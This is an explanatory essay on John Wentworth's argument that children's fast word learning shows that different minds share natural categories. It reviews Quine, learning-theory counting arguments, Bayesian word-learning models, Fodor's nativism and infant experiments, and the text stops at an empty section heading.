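# Unsupervised learning, word meaning and shared categories across minds

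## The argument from how quickly children learn words

Most children say their first word around their first birthday, and a literate adult knows an estimated 30,000 to 60,000 words, so a child has to learn at least a handful every day. A toddler can learn a word from just a few examples. After a parent hands over an apple and says "apple", and perhaps does the same with one or two more, the toddler can recognise apples by sight.

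Children can learn a word from a few examples. Philosophers and psychologists have long found this hard to explain, because a few examples leave open so much about what the word could mean. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), takes the same fact as evidence about minds in general. He argues that if children need so few examples, they must already have sorted the world into things that words could name. He also argues that people, dogs and neural networks (programs that learn from data by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections) must all sort the world in roughly the same way, since they can all learn roughly the same words. This language-learning argument starts from an old puzzle about translation and leads to a hypothesis about which concepts almost any kind of mind would form.

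### Quine's rabbit

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a language that no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "gavagai?" on other occasions and notes when the speaker agrees. Even if the speaker agrees exactly when a rabbit is in view, the word could mean a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Pointing does not help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a rabbit stage and at a rabbit part. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one requires knowing how the language expresses "same", and an odd translation of "same" can make an odd translation of "gavagai" fit the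 speaker's answers.

*Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarizes Quine as arguing that several schemes for dividing up what "rabbit" refers to make the same sentences true and the same sentences false, so there is no fact of the matter about which scheme is right. Philosophers including Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have offered counterexamples.

Developmental psychologists still use Quine's rabbit example but have mostly dropped that conclusion. Children end up with meanings close enough to those of the adults around them, and psychologists want to know how. The rival meanings they consider are also more ordinary than Quine's. In Samuelson and McMurray's *What does it take to learn a word*, "gavagai" might mean "hopping", "fluffy", "dinner" or "get it!". *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events* (Schoener, Johnson and Suanda, 2025) lists fruit, red delicious,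 stem and apple slice as rival meanings for "apple" even in the easy case, where the parent is handing over an apple. When a parent walks into the produce section and says "Let's not forget to buy apples", the word could refer to any fruit or vegetable on display, or to something that isn't there.

More examples would eliminate only some of these rival meanings. A child who takes "apple" to mean fruit will eventually see a pear that nobody calls an apple. But no example will correct a child who takes it to mean undetached apple part, since such a part is present whenever an apple is. Wentworth's argument concerns the meanings that more examples could eliminate, and its force comes from the number of examples that would take.

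Quine himself thought that something must be in place before a child can learn a word. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) says that learning to use a word depends on a resemblance between the present circumstances and the past ones in which people used it. He had earlier used the word "red" to explain why. Unless some things already look more alike to the child than others, a dozen rewards for saying "red" in front of red things would encourage the child to say it of a blue thing as much as of another red one. According to Samuelson and McMurray, the most widely accepted answer among psychologists for many years was that young learners have specialised abilities or innate knowledge that guide them to the right meaning. A common example is a bias towards taking a new word as the name of a whole object. Wentworth allows that such inborn guides may exist, but he attributes much of children's word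 learning to what they learn by looking around.

### The argument step by step

Wentworth states the argument in machine learning terms. A category is a set of things that a learner treats as one kind, such as apples. A label is a right answer attached to an example, such as the word "apple" spoken while an apple is in view. Supervised learning is learning from labeled examples. For example, a program receives thousands of photographs, each labeled "apple" or "no apple", and adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Unsupervised learning is finding structure in unlabeled data. Given the same photographs without labels, the program may still detect that a certain round, stemmed shape recurs, and group those pictures together.

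A learner's candidate meanings for a new word are the categories or concepts it already has and could attach the word to. If there are few of them and one is the category of apples, the learner has little left to do to learn the word "apple". Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell work through a simple case in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. Once a learner has sorted its data into clusters that hardly overlap, it needs only about one named example from each cluster to attach the words.

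With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The space of possible meanings is vast. There are far more possible rules for answering "does this picture contain an apple?" than a child could ever eliminate by seeing examples.

2. Children need very few examples, perhaps one to three for "apple".

3. So a child must have done nearly all the sorting before hearing the word, through built-in tendencies and general observation of the world. In machine-learning terms, unsupervised learning did the work, and the labelled examples only picked out one of the few candidates that remained.

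4. People understand one another. One person says a word, another guesses what it refers to, and they agree far more often than chance would allow. So different people must have roughly the same candidate meanings.

5. Dogs and neural networks can also learn roughly the same meanings. They usually need more examples than children do, but nowhere near the number that elimination without any head start would require.

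6. So a weak form of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds: a wide variety of minds learn approximately the same high-level concepts from the same world.

The first step is counting. The second is an observation about children, for which Wentworth casually cites "people with kids". The number of examples differs slightly in other versions of the argument. *Natural Latents* puts it at one to five instances of somebody pointing at a dog and saying "dog", while *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* puts it at a handful and sometimes just one.

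Much depends on what counts as having learned a word. Quine pointed out that a child who can recognise apple when it is around has not yet mastered "apple", because an adult also knows how much counts as one apple and how much as another. A toddler who says "apples" in front of a heap may mean only that there is heaped apple here. Psychologists often require less than mastery. Schoener and colleagues quote Paul Bloom's description of the usual standard, on which children have learned a word when they have "a rough idea" of what it refers to. They also cite evidence that even a word learned as early as "bottle" does not reach its adult meaning until early adolescence. Wentworth needs only the looser standard, because he claims only rough agreement.

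The third step involves two sources of help. One is the learner's inductive bias, or prior, which makes it prefer some generalisations over others before it sees any data. The other is observation without labels. The argument so far does not establish how much each contributes, so the step is consistent with a child having inherited the category of apples or having discovered it in the kitchen.

When a reader objected that toddlers also see many images that nobody labels as containing apples, Wentworth agreed and counted this as unsupervised learning. He added that most of what a child sees contains no apple, and the same is true of nearly every other kind of object. A parent who says "apple" just when one is in view therefore rules out many other possible meanings at once. The child might be born expecting any given kind of object to be rare, or might learn this by watching.

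The fourth step extends the argument from one mind to many. Two people mostly agree on what "dog" refers to although they have met different dogs, so each must be able to work out what the word refers to from a different sample. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain the observed data. *Natural Latents* builds on the point about samples by proposing that words attach to latent variables that any typical part of the data reveals. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* treats the agreement itself as an unsolved problem. If Alice and Bob both hear a story in which a fox jumps, something changes in each person's model of the world, but the two models may have quite different internal structures, and it is unclear what it would mean for the changes to match.

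Evidence from dogs and neural networks extends the claim beyond humans. Without it, the argument would show at most that humans, who all have the same kind of brain, share a set of candidate meanings.

The LessWrong wiki page *Natural Abstraction* states the conclusion more fully, in two parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same concepts. The language-learning argument supports only the second part. It gives a reason to think that shared concepts exist but doesn't establish what they consist of.

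### Learning from the world and learning from language

"Unsupervised" can refer to two different claims about where meanings come from, and they are easily confused. Wentworth's claim is about observing the world. *Natural Latents* describes it as "humans looking at the world and noticing statistical patterns which other humans also notice". A reader's comment under *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* gives the example of a child who sees a number of teddy bears and forms a concept of them before knowing any word for them. The child attaches the word to that concept later, when somebody points at a teddy bear and names it.

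The other claim is that a child or a program might learn what a word means from the other words used with it, without anybody pointing at anything. The preprint *Do young children learn words from the company they keep?* (2025) gives the example of a child who knows some fruit words and has heard them with "juicy". On hearing of a "juicy mango", the child might conclude that a mango is a fruit without ever having seen one. Learning about a word from the words it occurs with is called distributional learning. Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, rely on it far more heavily than any child. In the first and largest stage of their training, they predict the next piece of a text. Engineers often call this unsupervised too, because the right answers are already in the text and nobody has to add labels.

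A language model that handles the word "apple" well may not be evidence for Wentworth's claim about watching. The model learned from unlabelled text written by people who already had the category of apples, so it may have recovered their way of sorting the world. Its success would then leave open whether a learner could find the category by looking. The claim about watching does not establish the claim about language either. Infants might sort the things around them into apples, dogs and cups before they can speak, even if text alone carries too little information to convey what an apple is to a learner that has never seen one.

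Each claim can be tested on its own, because some learners have one kind of experience with little or none of the other. Many animals, and image networks trained on unlabelled pictures, get visual input without language, while models trained only on text get only language. Ordinary children get both at once, so evidence from them is harder to interpret. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly generic neural network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the network learned to link many everyday words to the things they name. Its training data paired words with scenes, so it had more to learn from than images or text alone, but nobody had marked which part of a scene a word referred to.

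### From acquisition to convergence

Whether different minds converge on the same meanings is a separate question from how children acquire them. Two children could both form their candidate meanings by watching and still end up with different ones, if they grew up among different things or if their languages led them to attend to different features. Two minds could also arrive at the same category in different ways, one through its genes and the other through years of observation.

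If different kinds of mind were found to share categories, the agreement could have several explanations. The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes it to the structure of the world, which any capable learner would come to reflect, but the causes may be more local. Humans may agree because they share a brain design. Dogs may learn some of our categories because people bred and train them, and an image network may reproduce them because people chose its pictures and often wrote the labels. Evidence that several kinds of mind agree about apples therefore has to come with an explanation of why they agree.

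Wentworth cares about the answer because it bears on alignment. If neural networks form basically human concepts by themselves, they may already contain concepts of the things people want, and it might take little extra work to aim a system at those. In a 2023 statement of his research plan, he gave roughly a 10 per cent chance to the most optimistic version of this, in which developers reward networks in the obvious ways and fix problems as they appear, although he expected the part about shared concepts to hold. A reader who quotes that passage under *The Plan 2025 Update* doubts that part, arguing that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind and would be less natural for an AI. The argument rests on examples such as apples and dogs, which are much easier cases.

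## How much of a word's meaning must be settled before it is heard

Wentworth begins the language-learning argument by counting the possible rules for applying the word "apple" to images. A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^8,000,000 such images, a number about 2.4 million digits long. A rule assigns yes or no to every image. Because each answer can be chosen independently of the others, there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules. A yes/no label supplies at most one bit of information, so a learner with no preference among the rules would need 2^8,000,000 labels, one for every possible image, to be certain of the right rule.

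Consider images made of four squares, each black or white. There are 16 possible images and 65,536 possible rules for labelling each image yes or no. Suppose a learner rules out none of these rules in advance. Whichever correct labels it has seen, half of the rules that still fit label a new image yes and half label it no. Even after it has seen labels for 15 images, two rules still fit, and they give different labels to the sixteenth. This learner can only guess about an image it hasn't seen, whereas a child who has learned "apple" can recognise new apples.

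Most of the images in Wentworth's count look like television static, and no child will ever see them, so it seems unfair to ask a learner to classify them. If a child could only ever see a billion different images, all equally likely, there would be 2^1,000,000,000 possible rules, far fewer than in his count. But a learner with no preference among these rules would still get only half of the unlabelled images right, so it would need labels for 900 million images even if 95% accuracy were good enough. It could manage with far fewer labels if it treated two views of the same apple as alike, but then it would already prefer some generalisations to others.

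So the count does establish that one to three labels cannot do the job alone. It is less clear what does the rest.

### Inherited preferences or observation

Wentworth first attributes the rest to "priors and general observations of the world", but when he restates this in machine-learning terms, he attributes it to unsupervised learning and omits the priors.

A reader commenting on Wentworth's post guessed that inductive bias does the vast majority of the narrowing among possible rules. Another replied that there was no need to guess. A network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of its connections, can represent at most 2^(6.4×10^13) different rules if each parameter takes up 64 bits, however it is trained. Picking out one of those rules therefore takes at most 6.4×10^13 bits, which is less than 2^46, whereas the original problem called for 2^8,000,000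 bits. Choosing the architecture, the fixed layout of the network, has removed nearly all the bits before the network receives a single picture.

The arithmetic is right, but it overstates how useful the architecture is. Any network of that size would remove at least as many bits, even one wired too badly to ever tell an apple from a shoe. The 64 trillion bits left over are still far more than a child could settle with three labels. Whether the network learns to recognise apples depends on which of the remaining rules it can reach easily and on what it learns from unlabelled pictures. The count doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

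In some animals, the inherited part of a skill seems large. The indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, learns to navigate by watching the night sky, and a bird raised in a planetarium with the wrong star map can stay permanently disoriented. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) conclude that the bunting has much of what it needs before it looks up, since a few observations of the sky are enough to fix the position of the north star.

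Wentworth could reply that his weak hypothesis already allows for priors. He calls the shared concepts natural in the sense that they come from the environment together with priors that many kinds of mind have in common. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the prior or the observation contributes more, so long as both are widely shared. This seems a fair defence, but it weakens the hypothesis considerably. The hypothesis no longer claims that unsupervised learning settles nearly all of a word's meaning, only that labels settle very little of it. It also now covers only minds with suitable priors, so a mind built very differently might observe the same world and sort it into different categories.

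Another reader objected to where the count starts, pointing out to Wentworth that by the time a child learns "dog" from a few examples, the child already has concepts of objects, animals, heads, eyes and legs, and only has to notice how dogs differ from other mammals in size, fur or ears. The reader estimated the size of the remaining problem at about 2^8, and doubted that anybody could name 500 attributes of mammals that matter for learning a new species.

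Layers help, but they don't remove the need for a prior. If mammals differed only in eight yes/no attributes, there would be 256 possible descriptions and 2^256 ways to sort them into dogs and everything else, far too many for a handful of labels to narrow down. If the learner expects a word to pick out a fixed combination of attributes, such as "barks and has a tail, whatever its colour", then each attribute is required, forbidden or irrelevant, which leaves 3^8, or 6,561, rules. The first dog cuts these to 256, because each attribute must now either match that dog's or be irrelevant. A second dog that differs from the first in four attributes leaves 16.

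Learning in layers also means that labels may have contributed more than the count for a single word suggests. A child hears few labels for "dog" but has already heard many in total for earlier words, such as "eye", "leg" and "cat". Learning those words from people may have drawn the child's attention to the attributes that "dog" depends on.

### Why a short list is not enough

Suppose all this preparation leaves a toddler with 10,000 candidate meanings. Choosing one takes about 13.3 bits of information, so 14 well-chosen yes/no questions would always be enough. But children don't get to choose the questions and have to learn from whatever examples come along.

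A standard result in learning theory applies here if one of the candidates is correct and the examples are random samples of the things the child will meet. A candidate is bad if it gives the wrong answer for more than 5% of those things. The probability that a bad candidate agrees with one random labelled example is at most 95%, and the probability that it agrees with all m examples is at most 0.95^m, which is less than e^(−0.05m). Even if nearly all 10,000 candidates are bad, the chance that any bad one agrees with every example is less than 10,000 × e^(−0.05m). For this bound to be at most 5%, m must be at least (ln 10,000 + ln 20) / 0.05, or about 244.1. So 245 random labelled examples are enough to give the child, with 95% probability, a meaning that is right at least 95% of the time.

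This is a guarantee for the worst case, and a real learner may need far fewer examples. But the guarantee depends only weakly on the length of the list. A million candidates would raise the figure from 245 to 337, and ten would only lower it to 106, so a shorter list doesn't explain how a child gets by with three examples. For the trillion-parameter network, with only its architecture to guide it, the figure is about 890 trillion.

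If no object falls under two candidate meanings, a single object that somebody calls "apple" settles the word's meaning, whether there are ten candidates or 10,000. The clusters in Wentworth and Lorell's simple case have this property. The example has to be positive, because learning that a shoe is not an apple only eliminates the candidate "shoe". Few-shot learning, which means learning from a handful of examples, therefore needs candidates that are well separated as well as few.

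Ordinary words are harder to match to categories. The same animal is a Dalmatian, a dog, a mammal, an animal and perhaps a pet, and English has a word for each. A child who knew all five categories and heard the animal called a "fep" would have five possible meanings to choose from. Hearing the word used for more Dalmatians would never rule out "dog" or "animal", since every Dalmatian is both.

### Learning from a suspicious coincidence

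If four things in a row are called feps and all four are Dalmatians, people seem to infer that "fep" probably doesn't mean "dog", because four dogs picked at random are unlikely to all be Dalmatians. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) builds a model of word learning on this kind of inference.

Their learner starts with a set of candidate meanings and a prior probability for each. It assumes that the examples are random samples of the things the word applies to. If a candidate h covers a certain number of objects, then the probability of drawing any particular one is 1 divided by that number. For n examples that all fall under h,

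probability of the examples if h is right = (1 / size of h)^n

and if any example falls outside h, the probability is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. The learner multiplies the result by the prior for h and rescales the products so that they add up to one. To decide whether a new object is a fep, it adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that include the object.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 Dalmatians, 40 dogs and 200 animals, and that the priors are 10% for "Dalmatian", 80% for "dog" and 10% for "animal". After one Dalmatian, each prior is divided by the size of its category, giving 0.1/10, 0.8/40 and 0.1/200, so "dog" has a probability of about 66% and "Dalmatian" 33%. After three Dalmatians, each prior is divided by the cube of the size, and "Dalmatian" rises to 89% while "dog" falls to 11%. The learner's confidence that a poodle is a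 fep drops from 67% to 11%, although the two extra examples ruled out none of the three meanings.

The prior has to be uneven for any of this to work. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gave equal probability to every possible set of objects, the size principle would favour the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples. The learner would conclude that "fep" applies only to the things it has already heard called feps. By Wentworth's count, such a learner could only guess about new cases, but with the size principle it would reject them.

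To test the model, they first showed 22 students one or three photographs of animals, vegetables or vehicles as examples of a made-up word. The students then picked out everything else the word applied to from 24 test pictures. Next, 36 three- and four-year-olds did a similar task with toys, helping a puppet who spoke a different language. The children's choices followed the same pattern but were noisier, perhaps because choosing freely among 24 toys was too hard for them. In a third experiment, with another 36 children, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked whether each was a "fep". The table gives the percentage of test items that the students in the first experiment and the children in the third accepted. For a word first applied to a Dalmatian, "same kind" means dogs of other breeds and "wider class" means other animals.

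| Examples of the new word | Students, same kind | Students, wider class | Children, same kind | Children, wider class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of one breed or variety | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three of one kind, such as different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three from a wider class, such as different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Three near-identical examples made both groups much stricter than one example did. In the third experiment, the experimenter named the single object three times and each of the three objects once, so every child heard the word three times. The children's greater strictness therefore didn't come from hearing the word more often. A learner that only counts how often a word and a set of features occur together would have treated the two conditions alike.

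In later work with simple novel objects, Xu and Tenenbaum found that how broadly children understood a new word depended on who picked the examples. When the experimenter named three similar objects, children took the word narrowly. When the experimenter named one and the child chose two more like it, children took the word more broadly, even though the three objects were essentially the same. The size principle should not apply in the second case, because a child who doesn't yet know the word can't be drawing a random sample of the objects it refers to.

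These results explain how word learning can be fast even when candidate meanings overlap, but they also show the limits of learning from one example. Given a single object, children extended the word to others of the same kind only 40% of the time. Under the model, this is reasonable because one example leaves more than one meaning plausible.

### Where the model gets its candidates

The model's success depends on candidate meanings supplied in advance. Xu and Tenenbaum asked the students in the first experiment to rate how similar pairs of the objects were, and a standard clustering program turned the ratings into a tree, with Dalmatians inside dogs and dogs inside animals. Each branch was a candidate, and branches that stood well apart from their neighbours got a higher prior. With an adjustment that favoured everyday categories such as dogs and trucks, the model's predictions correlated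 with the students' choices at 0.99, compared with 0.89 without it. The adjustment did not improve the predictions for children (0.91 without it, 0.89 with it), so people may acquire a strong preference for everyday categories as they learn how words are used.

The fit of 0.99 to the students is less impressive than it seems, because they rated similarity after the word-learning task and were told to use the features that had mattered to them in that task. The tree built from these ratings therefore already reflected some of the behaviour that the model was meant to predict. The model's predictions for the children used the same adult tree.

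Nematzadeh, Grant and Stevenson (2015), in *A Computational Cognitive Model of Novel Word Generalization*, criticise the model for having a complete taxonomy and adult similarity judgements built in. Their own learner updates a word's meaning one example at a time and starts without the information that Dalmatians are dogs. It still simulates the patterns in adults' and children's choices, including their preference for everyday categories, without a bias towards those categories. But it receives each object as a short list of features, such as "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", and has information about which features are equally specific. Nematzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this representation still encodes some knowledge of the taxonomy, and they leave it to future work to show that a learner could acquire that knowledge from the input.

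Both models start from roughly where Wentworth thinks a toddler is before hearing the word, and neither shows how a toddler gets there. Xu and Tenenbaum believe that the concepts are mostly in place by the time children learn the words, but they don't conclude that the concepts are innate. A child could build the tree by clustering the objects it has seen, which is the sort of unsupervised learning Wentworth has in mind. They also allow that a new word that fits none of the existing candidate concepts might prompt a child to form another, in which case the word would come before the concept.

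### Fodor's claim that concepts are innate

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the candidates could not be learned at all. Rule and Piantadosi trace his argument through three versions. The first, from 1975, starts from the idea that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and testing that hypothesis against experience. To test whether "fep" means "dog", a learner must already be able to represent dogs. Experience can then change how strongly the learner believes the hypothesis, but it cannot supply the concept that the hypothesis is about. The learner in the last experiment's model fits this description well, since examples move probability between candidates but never add new ones.

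That still left room for building complex concepts out of simple ones, such as "purple accordion" out of "purple" and "accordion". In 1981 Fodor argued that this rarely happens with concepts expressed by a single word. Philosophers and linguists had tried to define such concepts in terms of simpler ones and had nearly always failed. If these concepts have no parts, he reasoned, people can't build them from simpler ones, so nearly all of them must be innate, including "carburetor". Experience could trigger a concept but not teach it. Fodor wrote of this conclusion, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he held that even "green or triangular" could not be learned, though he suggested that people might learn a typical example and that the brain might then produce the concept by a process other than learning.

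Many critics found the conclusion absurd but disagreed about where the mistake lay. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for every future culture and its inventions. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis proposed that a child who meets an animal of an unfamiliar shape creates a new mental symbol for it, guided by a tendency to sort things by shape and to assume that members of a natural kind share a hidden essence. Susan Carey argued that children construct number concepts by mapping the list of counting words onto small sets of objects. Georges Rey replied that such children must already have had the capacity to express those concepts, and so in a sense already had them.

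Rey uses "possess" in a very weak sense. If some setting of its parameters would let the trillion-parameter network recognise apples, then the network possesses the concept of an apple before any training, along with every other concept it could learn. Carey complained that on this usage even the most extreme opponent of innate ideas would have to agree with Fodor.

Rule and Piantadosi reply to Fodor in three parts. First, they argue that human minds, like general-purpose computers, can in principle carry out any computation, so learning a concept cannot be what gives a mind the power to express it. In practice, memory is limited, and learning does extend what a mind can express. A mind that can combine at most five symbols cannot form a thought that needs six, but if it groups the six into two sets of three and names each set, it needs only two symbols. Second, they argue that a concept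 that isn't made of simpler concepts may still have parts. For example, a letter stored in a computer is made of bits rather than smaller letters.

Their third proposal is to treat possession as a matter of degree. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the information the learner still has to take from its surroundings to represent it. The degree of possession is T(c) − R(c). They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. A program with only a keyboard possesses almost none of the book, since nearly all the information must come from the typist. A program with nineteen unlabelled buttons that each insert one chapter lacks only the right order. There are 19! possible orders, about 1.2×10^17, so choosing the right one takes about 57 bits, and the program possesses the other 586,943.

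A defender of Fodor could answer that this addresses a different question, because Fodor was asking where the space of possible concepts comes from, and the formula measures how easy it is to reach a given concept in that space. Rule and Piantadosi would accept that the space is fixed, but they deny that this makes the concepts innate in any useful sense. They seem right, for the reason Carey gave.

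Their measure also fits Wentworth's toddler, who has 10,000 candidate meanings and so needs only about 13.3 bits from other people. The toddler already has the rest of the concept of an apple, and T(c) − R(c) would be the same whether that came from the child's genes or from months in the kitchen. But an adult who learns what a carburetor is in a class on car repair may get nearly all of the concept from the class, so quick learning of "apple" is no reason to think that different minds already have a candidate meaning for "carburetor" before they hear the word.

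## What experiments with infants and toddlers show

Wentworth relies on the claims that toddlers can learn a word from a few examples and that they already have the category when they hear its name. Psychologists have tested both claims, usually with made-up words that no child could have heard before.

### Learning a word from one exposure

In a study published in 1978, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett introduced preschool children to the word "chromium" as a name for the colour olive. An adult asked for "the chromium tray, not the red one" without explaining the word. More than a week later, the children still remembered something about what it meant. Psychologists use the term fast mapping for a child's ability to pick out what a new word refers to after one or a few exposures. The child's knowledge is still partial at this point, according to *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults*,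 a review of later research. A child might recognise the sound of "chromium" and know that it names a colour without being sure which one.

Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, gave a harder task to 72 children aged 24 to 36 months. The children saw pictures on two screens. On six of the trials, one screen showed a familiar object, such as a ball, and the other showed an odd tool or utensil. A recorded voice then said "Point at the glark", or used another made-up word, and the child had three seconds to respond. The children pointed to the unfamiliar object on 59.7% of these trials. When the voice named a familiar object, they were right 76.6% of the time.

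About a minute after the last trial, each child saw all six newly named objects together and had to touch one of them on request. Thirty-nine percent chose correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. If the children who didn't know the word touched an object at random, only about 27% of all the children had retained it. Children who had pointed correctly when they first heard the word did better (52%) than those who had pointed to the wrong object or not at all (28%). But even the second group did better than chance, so some children had apparently learned a word without showing it at the time.

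Younger children seem to forget more. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson (2008) taught eight new words to 24-month-olds, who were good at choosing the right object when they first heard each word but did no better than guessing five minutes later. *What does it take to learn a word* uses this result to separate two abilities that earlier research had often treated as one: working out which object an adult wants, and storing the link between the object and the word. A child may do the first without the second, and many earlier studies tested children without a delay.

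How the adult introduces the word also matters. *Remembering New Words* reports that the two-year-olds in Horst and Samuelson's study did remember words for five minutes if an experimenter named the object directly. The same review describes an experiment by Haley Vlach and Catherine Sandhofer in which around 10% of three-year-olds remembered a new word a month later. Just over 60% remembered it when the experimenter had shaken the object to draw attention to it, repeated the word several times and got the child to say it. Wentworth's parent, who hands over an apple and names it, is more like the experimenters who gave this help than like a voice asking for a glark.

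But a child can remember which object was the glark without knowing what "glark" means. Spiegel and Halberda showed the children the same pictures again, so a child could succeed by linking a sound to one picture. A child who has learned "apple" in Wentworth's sense can recognise apples that nobody has named. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this ability, and after a single example children more often than not failed to extend the word.

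Children also draw the boundaries of words differently from adults. A toddler may overextend a word, calling horses and cows "doggie", or underextend it, using "car" only for the family's own car. Overextension is hard to interpret. A child who doesn't know the word "horse" may say "doggie" as the nearest word available, and may still choose the dog when asked to find the doggie. Underextension is easy to miss, because a child who says nothing when another car goes by gives no sign of having excluded it.

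All of this is compatible with Wentworth's count, because even 100 examples, rather than three, would be a negligible fraction of what a learner with no preferences needs. The experiments do weaken a more specific inference, that a child's candidate meanings must be so few and so distinct that one example is enough to identify the right one. A child who learns a rough meaning at once and spends months adjusting it could be choosing among many overlapping candidates.

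### Finding the referent in an ordinary scene

In most fast-mapping studies, the child chooses between two or three objects on a plain background. A kitchen contains hundreds of things that a word could refer to, and parents often talk about things that aren't there.

Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, measured how well people can guess a word from an ordinary scene in which it is used. They took 288 clips, each 40 seconds long, of parents using 24 common nouns and 24 common verbs with infants aged 12 to 15 months. They muted the clips, played a beep when the parent said the chosen word, and asked 37 adults to guess it. Fewer than a third of the guesses were right for 90% of the clips. At least half were right for only 7% of the clips, all involving nouns for whole objects, such as "ball" or "horse". Preschoolers who did a shorter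 version found the same clips easy and hard as adults did. Their guesses were right 53% of the time for the easy clips and 22% for the hard ones.

The adults in this test only had to guess which familiar English word the parent used. They already had categories such as balls and horses, and a name for each, but in most scenes they still couldn't tell which one the parent was talking about. So a learner who already has the right candidate meanings must still work out which one the speaker has in mind.

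The 90% figure probably exaggerates the difficulty for infants learning their first nouns. For nouns that name concrete objects, Medina and colleagues found about one highly informative clip for every five uninformative ones. Their viewers also saw the scenes from across the room. *What does it take to learn a word* points out that in head-mounted camera footage, a toddler, with short arms and a low viewpoint, often has only one or two objects in view when a parent names something.

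Children can also resolve an ambiguous scene by comparing it with later ones. If a child hears "ball" with a ball and a shoe in view, and later with a ball and a cup, the ball is the only object present both times. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Yu and Smith, in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, tested it on 38 university students. In the hardest condition, the students saw four unusual objects and heard four made-up words at a time, with no sign of which word went with which object. They heard each of 18 words six times in less than six minutes. They then chose the object for each word from four pictures and got almost 10 of the 18 right, when guessing would have given 4.5. With only two objects and two words at a time, they got more than 16 right. Before the test, many of the students told the experimenters they were sure they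 hadn't learned any of the words.

In a second experiment, students learned about five words out of a set of nine but more than nine words out of a set of 18, although each word in the larger set came up less often. With a larger vocabulary, a word appears with any particular wrong match less often by chance, so the correct match is easier to spot. Smith and Yu later reported cross-situational learning in infants too.

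Medina and colleagues doubted that people keep such tallies outside the laboratory. They showed adults five clips for each of 12 made-up words. When an informative clip came first, 66% of the guesses after it and 37% of the final answers were right. Significantly fewer final answers were right when the same clip came third or last, although these viewers had seen the same five scenes. Guesses did not improve over five uninformative clips in a row. Medina and colleagues concluded that people form a single guess, check it against the next scene and drop it only if it fails, without remembering the alternatives. They also pointed out that studies like Yu and Smith's mostly report final scores, which someone learning this way could also achieve.

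Psychologists still disagree about which account is right, but on either one, the number of examples a child needs depends on what counts as an example. A child may hear "ball" dozens of times before learning it, but most of the useful information comes from the few occasions when it was obvious what the parent meant.

### Pointing and gaze

A parent who points at a ball, or looks at it, while naming it shows the child which object the word refers to. Wentworth's two categories leave this information out. Pointing isn't a label, since it doesn't name anything, and the child couldn't have learned what the parent was referring to from unlabelled scenes. In machine learning terms, the word alone is like a label for a whole picture, and pointing adds a box around the ball.

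According to *The social brain*, infants can tell whether a parent is naming an object for their benefit or a word and an object merely occur together. In *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* (Bannard and Tomasello, 2012), 24-month-olds came across new words either while interacting with an adult or without any interaction. When the experimenter asked them to point to the right object, they succeeded only with the words from the interaction. But when the researchers measured where they looked, the children looked at the right object in both cases. Bannard and Tomasello suggest that the two tests measure different kinds of learning.

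Toddlers may need very little insight into other minds to benefit from such cues. They like to look at whatever is in their mother's hands, and parents often name whatever the child is already looking at. *Grounding Word Learning in Space* goes further and proposes that sharing a space with an adult may allow the apparent mind-reading to develop.

These cues reduce the ambiguity that Medina and colleagues measured, but they explain little about how a child gets the category. Picking out one object among 100 takes fewer than seven bits of information, and pointing at a Dalmatian still leaves open how widely the word applies.

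### Categories before names

Infants form some categories long before they can understand words for them. Researchers usually test this by measuring how long infants look at things. An infant who has seen many things of one kind gets bored and looks at them less, then looks longer at something that seems different. In the 1990s, Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and their colleagues showed three- and four-month-olds a series of photographs of different cats. When the infants then saw a new cat next to a dog, they looked longer at the dog. They had evidently grouped the cats together without hearing a name for them.

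This is good evidence that grouping doesn't require labels, but weaker evidence that the infants already had a category of cats. They may have formed the group during the session from the photographs they had just seen. In this test, having a category means noticing a visible difference between two sets of animals. An adult's concept of a cat includes much more, such as the fact that kittens grow into cats. Quinn and Eimas thought that children start with groupings based on appearance and later reorganise them into a hierarchy of kinds, whereas others hold that more abstract information is available from the start.

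Infants don't have long to build categories without any influence from words. Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley (2012) found that infants aged 6 to 9 months tend to look towards a picture of a familiar food or body part when a parent names it. Knowing a word in this test means only that the infant looks towards the right picture more often than chance when hearing it. But infants are already connecting some words with things by the middle of their first year, while many of their categories are presumably still forming. From then on, observation and naming overlap, so it is hard to tell which came first for any particular word.

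### Training networks on what a child sees and hears

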